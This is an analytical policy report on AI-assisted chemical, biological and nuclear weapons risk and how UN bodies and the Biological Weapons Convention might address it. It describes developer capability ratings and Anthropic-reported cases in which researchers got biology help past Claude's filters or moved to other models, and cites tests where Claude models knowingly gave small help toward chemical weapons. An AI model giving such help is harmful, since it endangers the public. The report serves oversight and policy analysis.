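AI companies test their models before release, and some have set thresholds at which they must add safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, calling this a precaution because its tests could no longer rule out dangerous help with weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that July, treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry. That rating is for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence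 that the agent could do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for governments, describes how several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger.

Claude Opus 4 was also available to one group in the Hong trial, with its safety filters switched off, but that group completed the core tasks no more often than the other. A "High" rating is a precaution and does not prove that AI helps novices build weapons.

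Anthropic now has two thresholds that each cover both chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

In its June 2026 system card, the test report that accompanies a model, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same classification. On 1 September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, which is firmer wording than "treat as having", and again concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached CB-2.

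These ratings describe what a model could do without safeguards. Anthropic says that in Fable 5, the version on general sale, smaller AI systems screen for dangerous biology requests and pass them to a weaker model. As a result, legitimate biologists get somewhat less help. These safeguards also don't cover models that people can download and run themselves.

Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. It has a commercial reason to find its models safe enough to sell, and perhaps also to find them impressively powerful. Outside testing would carry more weight at the UN. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that might provide some. Hindustan Times reports up to £200 million in commitments to it from OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside £100 million from the government, so the lab will need to show that it is independent of both companies.

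### What Anthropic found its users doing

Tests show what a model can do, but not whether anyone uses it that way. Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic claims to be the first company to publish such evidence. It withholds the scientists' names and countries and does not assert that they meant harm.

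Some news articles describe these as attempts that the company blocked. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, is one example. In fact the outcomes varied a good deal:

- **Case 1.** Filters stopped a request for help with a grant application to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and sent the sensitive questions to other companies' models. Claude later helped to edit papers from the same research.
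- **Case 2.** A researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt a dangerous animal virus to mammals. The filters on stronger models confined this work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged the help to be mostly clerical.
- **Case 3.** Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, in about an hour. The filters did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
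- **Cases 4 and 5.** Two researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. The filters let most of it through by design, since they look for known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

All of this research could have peaceful uses, and vaccine developers do similar work. Anthropic was worried by the combination of subject, institution and concealment. In the first case, for example, the application described the research as civilian, but it was to take place at a military institute. Concealment does not by itself show harmful intent, because a scientist in a country without access to Claude has to hide to use it for anything. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

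These cases involve trained people with laboratories, several of them on state programmes, whereas the Hong trial involved beginners. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London quoted by Digi24, argues that AI amplifies such organisations' existing expertise rather than replacing it. Digi24 reports that experts consider this the more immediate risk.

### Chemical weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemical misuse than on biological misuse, and there seems to be no chemical counterpart to the Hong trial. Developers' ratings don't fill this gap. Anthropic's thresholds and OpenAI's "High" category each cover chemical and biological weapons together, so a rating alone doesn't show how much of the concern is chemical.

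In the best-known experiment, researchers changed an AI model for drug discovery so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within six hours it had designed 40,000 candidate molecules. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. A long list of possible poisons is of limited use to a terrorist, because effective ones have been public knowledge for decades and the difficulty is in making and spreading them. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in its Japanese edition, recounts the experiment but adds that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

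A second piece of evidence concerns whether models refuse to help. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports on tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while operating a computer for a user, knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts towards chemical weapons. The tests show that the safeguards did not always work, but not that the help would have brought anyone much closer to a weapon.

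The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo suggests that production and delivery are serious obstacles. The cult had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but the gas was impure and the method of release was crude, which kept deaths far below what the cult's resources might suggest. A good AI assistant might have helped the chemists with some of these problems, but it would again have been helping people who already had skills.

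### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), and AI's advice cannot replace it. Only states have built the large industrial plants needed to produce it. These plants are expensive and hard to hide, and IAEA inspectors monitor them in most countries. A terrorist group would therefore have to steal the material or get it from a government.

Knowledge became a weaker barrier to nuclear weapons long before AI. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Nobody has built a bomb that way since, because a design is no use without fissile material. Even an AI model that explained nuclear physics perfectly would therefore add little for a non-state group.

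AI could still help with supporting tasks, such as planning a theft, breaking into a site's computers or disguising purchases for a state's secret programme. The Russian purchasing case makes the last of these plausible, but it did not involve nuclear goods. A "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, is easier to make than a nuclear weapon because hospitals and factories keep suitable sources. It is also simple enough that AI probably adds little.

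### Claims in UN speeches

The cautious claims made at the UN best fit the evidence. In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that malicious use of AI by terrorists, criminals or states *could* cause death and destruction on a horrific scale. No later evidence contradicts this, but the warning is too general to guide government policy.

Several common claims about AI and weapons go further than the evidence supports. In the only large laboratory trial, more than nine in ten novices using AI failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided, which is evidence against the claim that AI now lets anyone make a biological weapon. The public evidence that terrorists are already building such weapons with AI is a suspected plot in which the chatbot's contribution is unclear. The common phrase "AI lowers the barriers to weapons of mass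 destruction" also extends the biological evidence to chemical weapons, where the evidence is thin, and to nuclear weapons, where the main barrier is a material that AI can't supply.

Other claims are out of date. A leading developer judges that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic background make a known weapon, so AI-assisted biology is no longer purely a future risk. Delegates who cite the Hong trial as reassurance are relying on models from the summer of 2025, and UNICRI's 2021 report on AI and terrorism predates every model discussed here.

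The best-documented users of AI in this field so far are professional scientists, some of them on state programmes. The usual emphasis on terrorists may therefore be the most important way in which the debate lags behind the evidence. Security services share that emphasis. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, has warned that AI could make biological weapons more dangerous in the hands of non-state actors. But if any of the scientists' work turned out to be for weapons, the government behind it would be breaking Article I of the BWC, and laws against terrorists would not address the problem.

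A delegate could defend the narrower claim that current AI models help novices with biology problems on a computer, that one leading developer judges its best model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and that no public trial has yet shown that AI makes novices much better at laboratory work. The next trial could change the last point, so the delegate should include a date with it.

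## Putting AI misuse into General Assembly disarmament resolutions

A delegate who wants other governments to endorse a claim like that can put it in a draft resolution for the General Assembly's First Committee. All 193 UN members sit on the Committee and none can block a text alone, but the resolution would not oblige any government to test an AI model or prosecute anyone.

AI is already on the Committee's agenda, mainly in resolutions about armed forces. A paragraph on AI misuse would fit much better in some of the resolutions on terrorists and biological weapons.

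### From draft to resolution

The Committee meets in New York every autumn. Its provisional timetable for 2026, in the UN's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), scheduled a general debate for 5 to 14 October, debates on particular subjects for the next two weeks, and voting for 30 October to 6 November. Drafts were due by noon on 15 October. Voting started earlier than planned, and by 27 October the Committee had adopted Japan's annual text on abolishing nuclear weapons with 150 votes in favour, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

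A draft can start with few sponsors. Mexico and five other states submitted the 2025 draft on AI in nuclear command, and ten more joined later, according to the library record for the UN's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Netherlands already had 63 co-sponsors when it introduced a broader draft on military AI, according to UN Transcripts, an automatic record of UN meetings. States can join as late as just before voting begins, as the Congo did with a draft on weapons in space.

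Before a round of votes, delegations may explain their positions for up to five minutes. Sponsors may not explain their votes on their own drafts, so they have to argue for a draft when they introduce it. Any state can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph it dislikes. In 2025 delegations requested 160 votes on drafts or parts of drafts, and the First Committee adopted only 14 of its 63 texts without a vote, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

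After the First Committee votes, the same 193 states vote again in the plenary, usually in December. The totals change slightly, mostly because some delegations miss one of the votes, and sources often confuse the two results. For example, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints the plenary result for the nuclear AI text under the heading "First Committee Resolution". The reference number also changes, so the draft on military AI, A/C.1/80/L.46 in the Committee, became resolution 80/58.

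The Assembly cannot compel states, but it can assign work to the UN Secretariat, and this is often the most useful part of a resolution. In 2024 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI and report on them. In 2025 it set up three days of informal talks in Geneva for 2026, based on that report, and asked UNODA, which drafts most such reports, to summarise the talks for the Assembly's session that autumn. A request for a report can therefore keep a subject on the agenda for years, though it may lead only to more reports.

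### Resolutions on AI in armed forces

The resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications was new in 2025. It has four operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly requests or decides something:

1. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI will not decide by itself to use such weapons.
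3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which disarmament bodies and treaty meetings would develop.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda for 2026.

The General Assembly cannot enforce what the resolution "demands." All four paragraphs concern governments and their own arsenals, not terrorists or smugglers. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports experts' warnings that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch. The resolution's one indirect connection to non-state misuse is that a hacker outside any government might conceivably supply such data, and human oversight would offer some protection against it. But the resolution would do nothing to stop the same hacker from using AI to plan the theft of uranium.

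The Committee adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The plenary vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it both times, and the Central African Republic joined them in the plenary.

Resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain, is broader and had more support. It urges states to address the "opportunities and challenges" of military AI at every level, from national to global, and sets up the Geneva talks. The plenary adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Sources differ on the First Committee vote. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organization, gives 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions, while Klare gives 166 in favour.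 Reaching Critical Will's count is probably more reliable, because it also lists the totals for 14 votes on single paragraphs of the draft.

The Committee's work on military AI does mention non-state actors. The 2024 version of the text listed "proliferation to non-State actors" among the possible dangers, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The 2025 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, expresses concern that such weapons could spread "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". Both passages are about armed groups obtaining military systems. Neither clearly applies to a cult member who asks a commercial chatbot how to make a toxin, because the chatbot is not a military system.

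The Assembly's texts on civilian AI do not obviously fill this gap. In November 2026, its Second Committee, which handles economic matters, adopted a resolution on access to AI that expressly excludes military uses, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

### Why states voted against them

The United States voted for the military AI text in 2024 and against it in 2025. Its delegation said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. It also objected to central control over American "warfighters" and called any attempt to determine AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" that would stifle innovation (Bjertén and Varella, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, 2025). Klare links the change to President Trump's goal of American dominance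 in AI.

The objection about warfighters would not apply to a resolution on terrorists, but the objection about sovereignty might, especially if the text called on governments to regulate AI companies. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a resolution on misuse adopted despite American opposition would lack the support of the government best able to act on it.

Klare sees the American vote on the nuclear text as consistent with the same outlook, but that outlook cannot explain the British and French votes. Neither country voted against the broader resolution on military AI or abstained on it, so they presumably objected to something in the nuclear text. It was probably not the principle of human control, because in 2022 Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France may instead have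 objected to the Assembly making a "demand" about their own arsenals.

The 44 abstentions are harder to interpret. Bjertén and Varella, who support the resolution, point out that some allies that rely on American nuclear protection opposed it or abstained. Australia, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan and Switzerland were among the governments that explained their positions on the text. They disagree about most nuclear questions, so it would be risky to assume that the abstainers shared one objection.

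### Resolutions on terrorists, science and biological weapons

Several older resolutions come closer to the subject of misuse. The table gives each vote as the numbers for, against and abstaining.

| 2025 resolution | Committee | Plenary | Whose conduct it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Nuclear-armed states |
| AI in the military domain | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Armed forces |
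| Lethal autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Armed forces, with a mention of non-state actors |
| Terrorists and WMD | No vote | No vote | Non-state actors, through national measures |
| Role of science and technology | No vote | No vote | Governments, as users of new technology |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No vote | No vote | Members of the treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 151–10–13 | 155–9–11 | Members of the treaty |

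The resolution on preventing terrorists from acquiring WMD, which India has sponsored since 2002, is the closest match for AI misuse. Its long-standing operative paragraphs call on states to support international efforts against such acquisition and urge them to strengthen their own measures. These measures extend to the materials and technologies used to make the weapons, and those technologies could include an AI model that helps with the work. The resolution overlaps with the binding duties in Security Council resolution 1540, so a new paragraph on AI would mainly give governments a shared reading of how those duties apply to it. In 2025 no state explained its position on the text, which suggests that none objected strongly.

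India also sponsors the resolution on the role of science and technology in security and disarmament. It encourages states to use new technology for disarmament, such as checking that others comply with a treaty, and it led to a series of reports by the Secretary-General on scientific developments that could affect international security. The reports have covered AI and autonomous systems under one heading and biology and chemistry under another, although AI-designed viruses belong under both. A sponsor that wanted governments to consider the two fields together could request this in the next resolution, and UNODA could cover the subject in a report it already prepares.

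Such a report would help small delegations that have no scientists of their own. It would also have to condense several fast-moving fields into one UN document, and it could be out of date within months, as happened with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

The BWC resolution largely supports the treaty's meetings, and its sponsors try to keep it acceptable to everyone. The Assembly adopted a text on strengthening and institutionalizing the treaty without a vote in 2024, according to the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, and adopted another BWC resolution without a vote in 2025. A paragraph on AI could strengthen the case for a scientific advisory body for the treaty. But the treaty's members are still negotiating over that body by consensus, and some might resent an attempt to settle part of the negotiation in the Assembly.

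The resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a poor place to add a sentence about chatbots, despite its large majority. The 2024 version condemned chemical attacks in Syria and the United Kingdom and the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and nine states voted against it. In 2025 the Committee voted separately on 13 paragraphs, one of which passed with 75 votes in favour, 10 against and 60 abstentions. The sentence could easily be overlooked amid these disputes, or be voted against for reasons unrelated to AI.

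The resolution on new types of WMD is less promising than it sounds. Belarus has long sponsored it, normally every third year, and it reportedly received 177 votes in favour in November 2026. It asks the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, to watch for new kinds of weapon and recommend negotiations if they appear. Existing treaties already cover viruses and nerve agents designed as weapons using AI, and calling these weapons new could cast doubt on that coverage. The Conference also works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since 1996.

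### The Pact for the Future

World leaders agreed on a more general text, the Pact for the Future, in September 2024. It is a non-binding Assembly resolution whose chapter on peace and security includes disarmament commitments. Governments promise to strengthen measures that keep WMD from non-state actors and to prepare better for biological dangers, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

The Pact covers AI under a separate commitment on new technologies. The commitment's heading refers to misuse of these technologies, but its text on AI concerns military applications, whose risks governments agree to keep assessing. It also asks the Secretary-General to continue his reports on science and technology. The Pact endorses work on both parts of the problem without clearly connecting them. A delegate could cite the two commitments together to support a paragraph on AI-assisted terrorism.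 States that accepted the Pact could still object to the wording, but they would find it awkward to call the subject illegitimate.

### Adding a paragraph on misuse

Delegates already raise misuse in speeches, which don't require anyone else's agreement. In October 2025, during the First Committee's debate on chemical and biological weapons, Nepal expressed worry about "potential misuse and integration of AI and dual use technology" in WMD, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 14th plenary meeting* (2025). Norway warned that the tools to engineer pathogens were becoming more powerful and accessible, but didn't mention AI in that passage. South Korea welcomed President Trump's initiative to use AI in support of the BWC, but according to the transcript, its delegate called this an opportunity for AI "in the military domain". That is an odd label for helping to enforce a weapons ban,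 and it shows how easily military uses of AI are confused with its uses in arms control.

States that want to go further than a speech could add a short paragraph on AI to an existing resolution. The best candidate is the one on preventing terrorists from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, because it already covers the relevant actors and weapons. The paragraph could recognise that AI may help terrorists acquire these weapons, invite states to share what they know, and ask the Secretary-General to cover the subject in a report. It would not need to take a position on military AI or create a new organization.

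The main risk is that the text would lose its consensus. In 2025 the United States requested votes on three resolutions, on space weapons, development and the environment, that the Committee had adopted without a vote in recent years, and voted against all of them. It might do the same to a terrorism text that added AI. The sponsors would then have to decide whether the new paragraph mattered more than consensus. The United States would probably accept a request for information more easily than a call for AI regulation, particularly since it has proposed using AI to help enforce the BWC.

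A new resolution would attract more attention, and Mexico's nuclear text shows that a small group of states can get one adopted at the first attempt. It would also compete for time and money. Bjertén and Varella write that the UN's cash shortage made delegations weigh the cost of their 2025 proposals. Reaching Critical Will, which published their article, has called the Committee a "resolution-generating machine" whose members vote on much the same texts every year. The criticism is fair, but the repetition has some value. Because the military AI text was reintroduced in 2025, a recorded vote showed the change in the American position.

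The most ambitious course would be to create an expert group. In 2025 the Assembly voted 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to create one on nuclear disarmament verification. Its 21 specialists will serve in a personal capacity and can put their own views in the report when they fail to agree. A group on AI misuse with the same rule could report disagreements about uplift without one member blocking the rest. It would need to work much faster than the verification group, which will not meet until January 2027 and is due to finish its sessions in September 2029. On that schedule, a report on the AI models available when the Assembly created the group would be mostly out of date.

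## Bringing AI before the members of the Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) want regular scientific advice. Since 2023 their Working Group has been negotiating a science and technology mechanism that would report to them every year, and AI is an obvious subject for it. By the end of the August 2026 session, members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report that contains the plan for the mechanism. The rest includes questions that have divided them for decades, and any one member can still block the whole report.

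### How a scientific concern reaches members

Article XII of the BWC requires members to take new scientific and technological developments into account when they review how the treaty is working. No standing body tells them what those developments are. A scientist who thinks AI has changed the risk must therefore get access to a meeting, usually with a government's help.

The most formal way to raise AI is a working paper, which a member submits and the secretariat circulates. It can propose wording for others to adopt. Members have written few recently. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's reports, mentions four for the December 2025 session. Just before the August 2026 session, CBW Events knew of only one, an Iranian paper on attacks against peaceful medical and biological facilities.

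Side events are easier to arrange. Governments, UN offices, universities and charities hold them between official meetings, which in August 2026 meant the lunch break or 45 minutes before the morning session. Side events can include people who would never sit in a delegation, but they produce no agreed text. Two often run at once, so a one-person delegation has to miss one.

At the three-day annual meeting, members hear about the Working Group's progress and set dates. The review conference, held every five years, has more authority and can create new bodies. The 2022 conference asked the Working Group to design the science mechanism. Both meetings decide by consensus, so a warning from a side event may need a government sponsor and several years of negotiation before it changes anything.

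The Implementation Support Unit has four staff to support all this work. It began in 2006 with three full-time posts, and the 2022 conference added a fourth for 2023 to 2027 only. The staff handle the reports that members submit to build confidence in one another, and keep a database of offers and requests for technical help. In August they ran a sponsorship programme that brought 33 experts from developing countries to Geneva.

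The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, would make the fourth post permanent and add three more. Its passage on institutions assigns the three new staff to the science mechanism, a parallel mechanism on cooperation, and other tasks, but its annex on science describes three new posts that serve the science mechanism alone. The total of seven staff fits only the first version, so the science mechanism may get less help than its designers planned. The draft would also have the unit collect views from scientists in many fields, but "within existing mandates and available resources", which means without extra money.

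### AI in the record so far

AI came before BWC members mainly through events around their meetings. At an early one, held online on 14 November 2023, the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 scientific academies, gathered experts to discuss AI and the convention. By February 2024, AI-enabled protein design had received attention in BWC forums, according to the Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*.

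The October 2025 draft report refers to "emerging and converging technologies" but does not use the words "artificial intelligence". It encourages members to stay vigilant about these technologies, share what they learn, and voluntarily use horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. It also recommends that members take account of their national circumstances and relevant international instruments when they develop measures against the misuse of biology through such technologies.

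Like the treaty's ban, which defines weapons by their purpose, this general wording won't go out of date. But it doesn't require governments to consider AI, and most of these recommendations only encourage or invite action.

By August 2026 the subject was much more visible. UNODA lists several side events on AI at that month's session:

- On 17 August UNODA and AI Safety Asia, a non-governmental group, ran a simulation called "Outbreak Unknown". Teams of diplomats had to respond to a biological emergency involving AI, with no technical background required.
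- On 19 August the United States and Germany held a discussion of how AI tools could help to carry out the convention.
- On 20 August the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, offered a briefing with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

At the third of these, American and Chinese developers briefed the treaty's members. Its programme described frontier AI as beginning to lower the barriers posed by planning and by tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing. The public evidence supports this for planning but is weak for hands-on skill. A briefing by companies about their own products also needs an independent check, and the BWC has no body to do this.

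Frederico Meyer, the Working Group's chair, used his opening warning about AI-designed viruses to argue for the draft report. He told delegates that the technology was advancing quickly and that a gap might open between its capabilities and their collective ability to understand how to govern it and prevent its misuse. Closing that gap, he said, was "precisely why our work here matters".

This gave AI a more prominent place than a side event would have, but CBW Events' daily reports record no plenary discussion of it in the rest of the week. Delegates spent some of the second day working out whether "biannually" in a 2011 text meant twice a year or every two years. Guthrie observes that earlier sessions had discussed the purpose of science advice, while this one was mostly legalistic work on wording. That is normal at the end of a negotiation, but it means the members who will decide on the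 mechanism may not have considered AI together for some time.

### The proposed science and technology mechanism

The October 2025 draft sets out the mechanism in a decision that a review conference, or an earlier special conference, would adopt. Negotiators were still changing the details in August 2026, and the support unit circulated that session's seventh revision on 27 August. They have kept the structure of two standing bodies and some temporary ones.

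| Part | Who would sit on it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each member that nominates one | Make a broad first review of the chosen topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Study the same topics and write findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts each, including outsiders | Examine one narrow question by a deadline |

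The design is a compromise between openness and efficiency. A body in which all 189 members may have an expert lets each of them be heard, but it would struggle to write a precise report on protein design. A committee of 25 could write one, but at least 164 members would have nobody on it. One chair and two vice-chairs would lead the whole mechanism, which would give advice but have no authority over policy.

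Members would nominate experts to the Review Group, normally for three years. After consultations, the review conference would appoint the Reporting Committee from government nominees, seeking a mix of scientific fields, regions, and men and women. Everyone would serve as an individual, not as a government representative. Only citizens of member states could take part.

It is less clear whether committee members must first belong to the Review Group. One part of the October draft has the committee "drawn from" that group, while another lets each government put forward any qualified expert. The question came up on the last day of the August session, when delegates discussed how to fill vacancies. The United States wanted replacements to come from the Review Group, and Russia answered that candidates could be experts who had never taken part in it. According to UN Transcripts, the American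 delegate withdrew the suggestion but said her delegation had understood the rule differently. The members then agreed on the paragraph.

The October draft mentions universities, research institutions, "biological industry companies", and defence and military organizations as sources of experts for the committee. It does not mention software companies, where the people who know most about the newest AI models work. These people could more easily join a temporary working group, because its members may come from outside the mechanism and its chair may invite further specialists from industry.

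Such people would have an interest in the findings. The draft requires experts to disclose conflicts of interest and lets the chair ask them to stay out of a discussion. In August some delegations worried that this would be ineffective if nobody punished false declarations. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, replies that experts take declarations seriously because a false one could damage their reputation and funding. He is probably right about most academics, but his argument is weaker for experts whose employer or government wants a particular answer.

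**Annual reports.** Delegations disagreed about how often the mechanism should report. Some wanted a report each year, while others wanted only the review conference to consider reports. In August a small group guided by Pakistan found a compromise that the plenary accepted. The Review Group would report to members annually, and the review conference would receive a compilation covering five years.

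In the October draft, the smaller committee wrote the annual report to members. Under the new wording, reports go "through the Review Group", which appears to give the larger body a say over what reaches governments. The compromise also leaves unclear what members could do with a report between review conferences, because they have not settled the role of the annual meeting.

Under the October draft, the mechanism could answer a question about AI in about twelve months. The annual meeting could assign a specific topic in December. The Review Group would normally meet for four days within 90 days, and the committee would hold two three-day meetings later in the year. Members would have their answer at the next annual meeting. Some of the AI models the answer covered would be out of date by then, but this would still be a great improvement on a review every five years.

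A temporary working group would better suit a narrow question, such as what AI can do in designing toxins, but setting one up would be slow. The chair would propose the group to all members under a silence procedure, so any objection could stop it. The list of participants would then go through a second silence procedure, giving a member that disliked the subject another chance to object. The group would also need enough money to begin.

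**Disagreement and secrecy.** Under the October draft, all the bodies would adopt their reports by consensus but include "different and any minority views". This matters for AI because specialists disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. An expert who thought the majority alarmist could say so in the report without blocking the majority's view. The experts would meet in closed session, and the support unit "may" post their findings online. Closed meetings make it safer to discuss dangerous methods but harder for outside scientists to notice mistakes.

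### The trial run in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership, together with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, tested this two-layer design before the members had agreed on it. An online meeting in November 2023 imitated the open body and narrowed down the questions. A meeting in Trieste on 27 and 28 February 2024 imitated the committee. Its 38 participants came from all five UN regional groups, and the organizers also invited 20 online observers.

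The participants took roles as they would in the real mechanism. Peter McGrath of the InterAcademy Partnership chaired. The vice-chairs came from institutions in Switzerland, Trinidad and Tobago, Uganda and the United States, and the rapporteurs from Argentina and Iran. After three briefings, two groups each discussed how AI could help or harm international cooperation, and then how it could help or harm security.

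The participants considered AI-enabled protein design the capability most immediately relevant to the treaty. The tools that design proteins as drugs could also design toxins, or infectious proteins called prions. The participants thought a temporary working group that included virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists could usefully examine this. They also suggested a primer for governments that would define the main kinds of AI tool and explain what it takes to turn a digital design into a physical substance.

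The experts noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some worried that excitement about AI would draw attention away from traditional pathogens, which may be easier for an attacker to use. The experts also saw uses for AI in spotting outbreaks, screening DNA orders and summarising the information that members submit about their laboratories.

Some of their conclusions conflicted. Participants in one discussion concluded that AI tools could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share. Participants in another concluded that AI would widen the gap, because using it well takes money and expertise. The InterAcademy Partnership explains that the first group had not considered the cost of adopting and maintaining the tools. A real advisory body would need to notice this omission before telling governments that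 AI would help poorer members.

One limitation the participants listed was that protein design tools did not scale up to more complex things such as viruses. Genome-writing models have since produced working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, but not a virus that infects people. Under a five-year reporting cycle, the earlier judgment would have gone uncorrected for years.

The organizers concluded that the exercise had succeeded in convening such a body and simulating its discussions. That is fair, at least in practical terms, since the participants discussed a sensitive subject for two days and accepted a common record of it. An Iranian scientist helped write that record, although Iran's diplomats have been among the main objectors in the Working Group.

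The exercise was much easier than running the actual mechanism would be, though. The organizers chose the participants, whereas governments would nominate the mechanism's members. Everyone spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids reporting who said what. The group did not try to write recommendations, the step most likely to bring out political disagreement. The exercise also didn't show that two layers work better than one, since the smaller meeting raised many of the same points as the online one. The organizers attributed this to the breadth of the subject, but it might equally mean that the first meeting had not narrowed the subject enough.

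### AI as the first theme

Under the October 2025 draft, a review conference or special conference would choose broad themes for the mechanism by consensus, and the annual meeting could assign specific topics within them. The draft doesn't specify the first theme, but one proposal is to begin with AI and the life sciences.

That choice makes sense partly because the evidence on AI changes from year to year, so members would gain more from annual reports on it than on a slower-moving subject. The Trieste exercise has already produced a list of questions, and the theme includes vaccines, disease surveillance and access to software, so it offers something to governments that care more about cooperation than about weapons. Participants in Trieste thought AI could even be a standing item on the mechanism's agenda.

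But AI is not the only candidate topic for the science mechanism. At a side event in August, Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security presented mirror biology, which is research on molecules, and perhaps organisms, that are mirror images of natural ones. They suggested the mechanism as one way to follow this research. Discussing a theme as broad as AI and the life sciences could also use up ten meeting days a year on generalities.

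The proposal would need the support of the United States, which opposes most UN involvement in governing AI but co-hosted the August event on AI tools. The United States might accept an advisory body on biological weapons, though it would not accept a regulator. The members could limit the difficulty by choosing the broad theme and making protein design the first narrow topic. That would give the experts a question they could answer within a year and fit what the Trieste group considered most urgent.

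### Why the talks have taken so long

The 2022 review conference gave the Working Group fifteen meeting days a year and urged it to finish, preferably before the end of 2025. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The BWC Working Group* (2023), the conference could not agree on many details of how the group might operate, but many practitioners still considered its creation an advance. Earlier negotiations on a legally binding protocol with verification measures had collapsed in 2001.

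The December 2025 session ended without a final report. Meyer called an extra week in February 2026, which ended with "modest progress", according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2026). The number of days for the year was already fixed, so the August session was shortened by a week. When it opened, members had used 50 working days on substance and had ten left.

Part of the delay comes from the way delegations work. Delegates had informally agreed on many paragraphs before August, and Meyer expected to confirm them quickly. They reopened a number of them on the first morning, and he asked why governments sent people to informal talks if they would not stand by the result. Some had a reasonable explanation: five small groups had at one stage met on the same day, and delegations such as Australia's and Spain's said they had not attended every meeting. A compromise reached in one group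 therefore still needs the agreement of all 189 members.

#### The parallel mechanism on cooperation

In 2022 the members asked for a mechanism to support peaceful exchanges under Article X, as well as the science mechanism. In the October 2025 draft, the Article X mechanism would have a steering group of 20 members to recommend projects, such as laboratory training or better disease detection, and a voluntary fund to pay for them. In August delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other. Guthrie takes this as a sign of how closely members connect them politically.

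Governments that mainly want practical help have little reason to approve the science mechanism first and hope for the other one later, and governments that mainly want scientific advice have little reason to do the opposite. A dispute over laboratory funding can therefore delay a report on AI.

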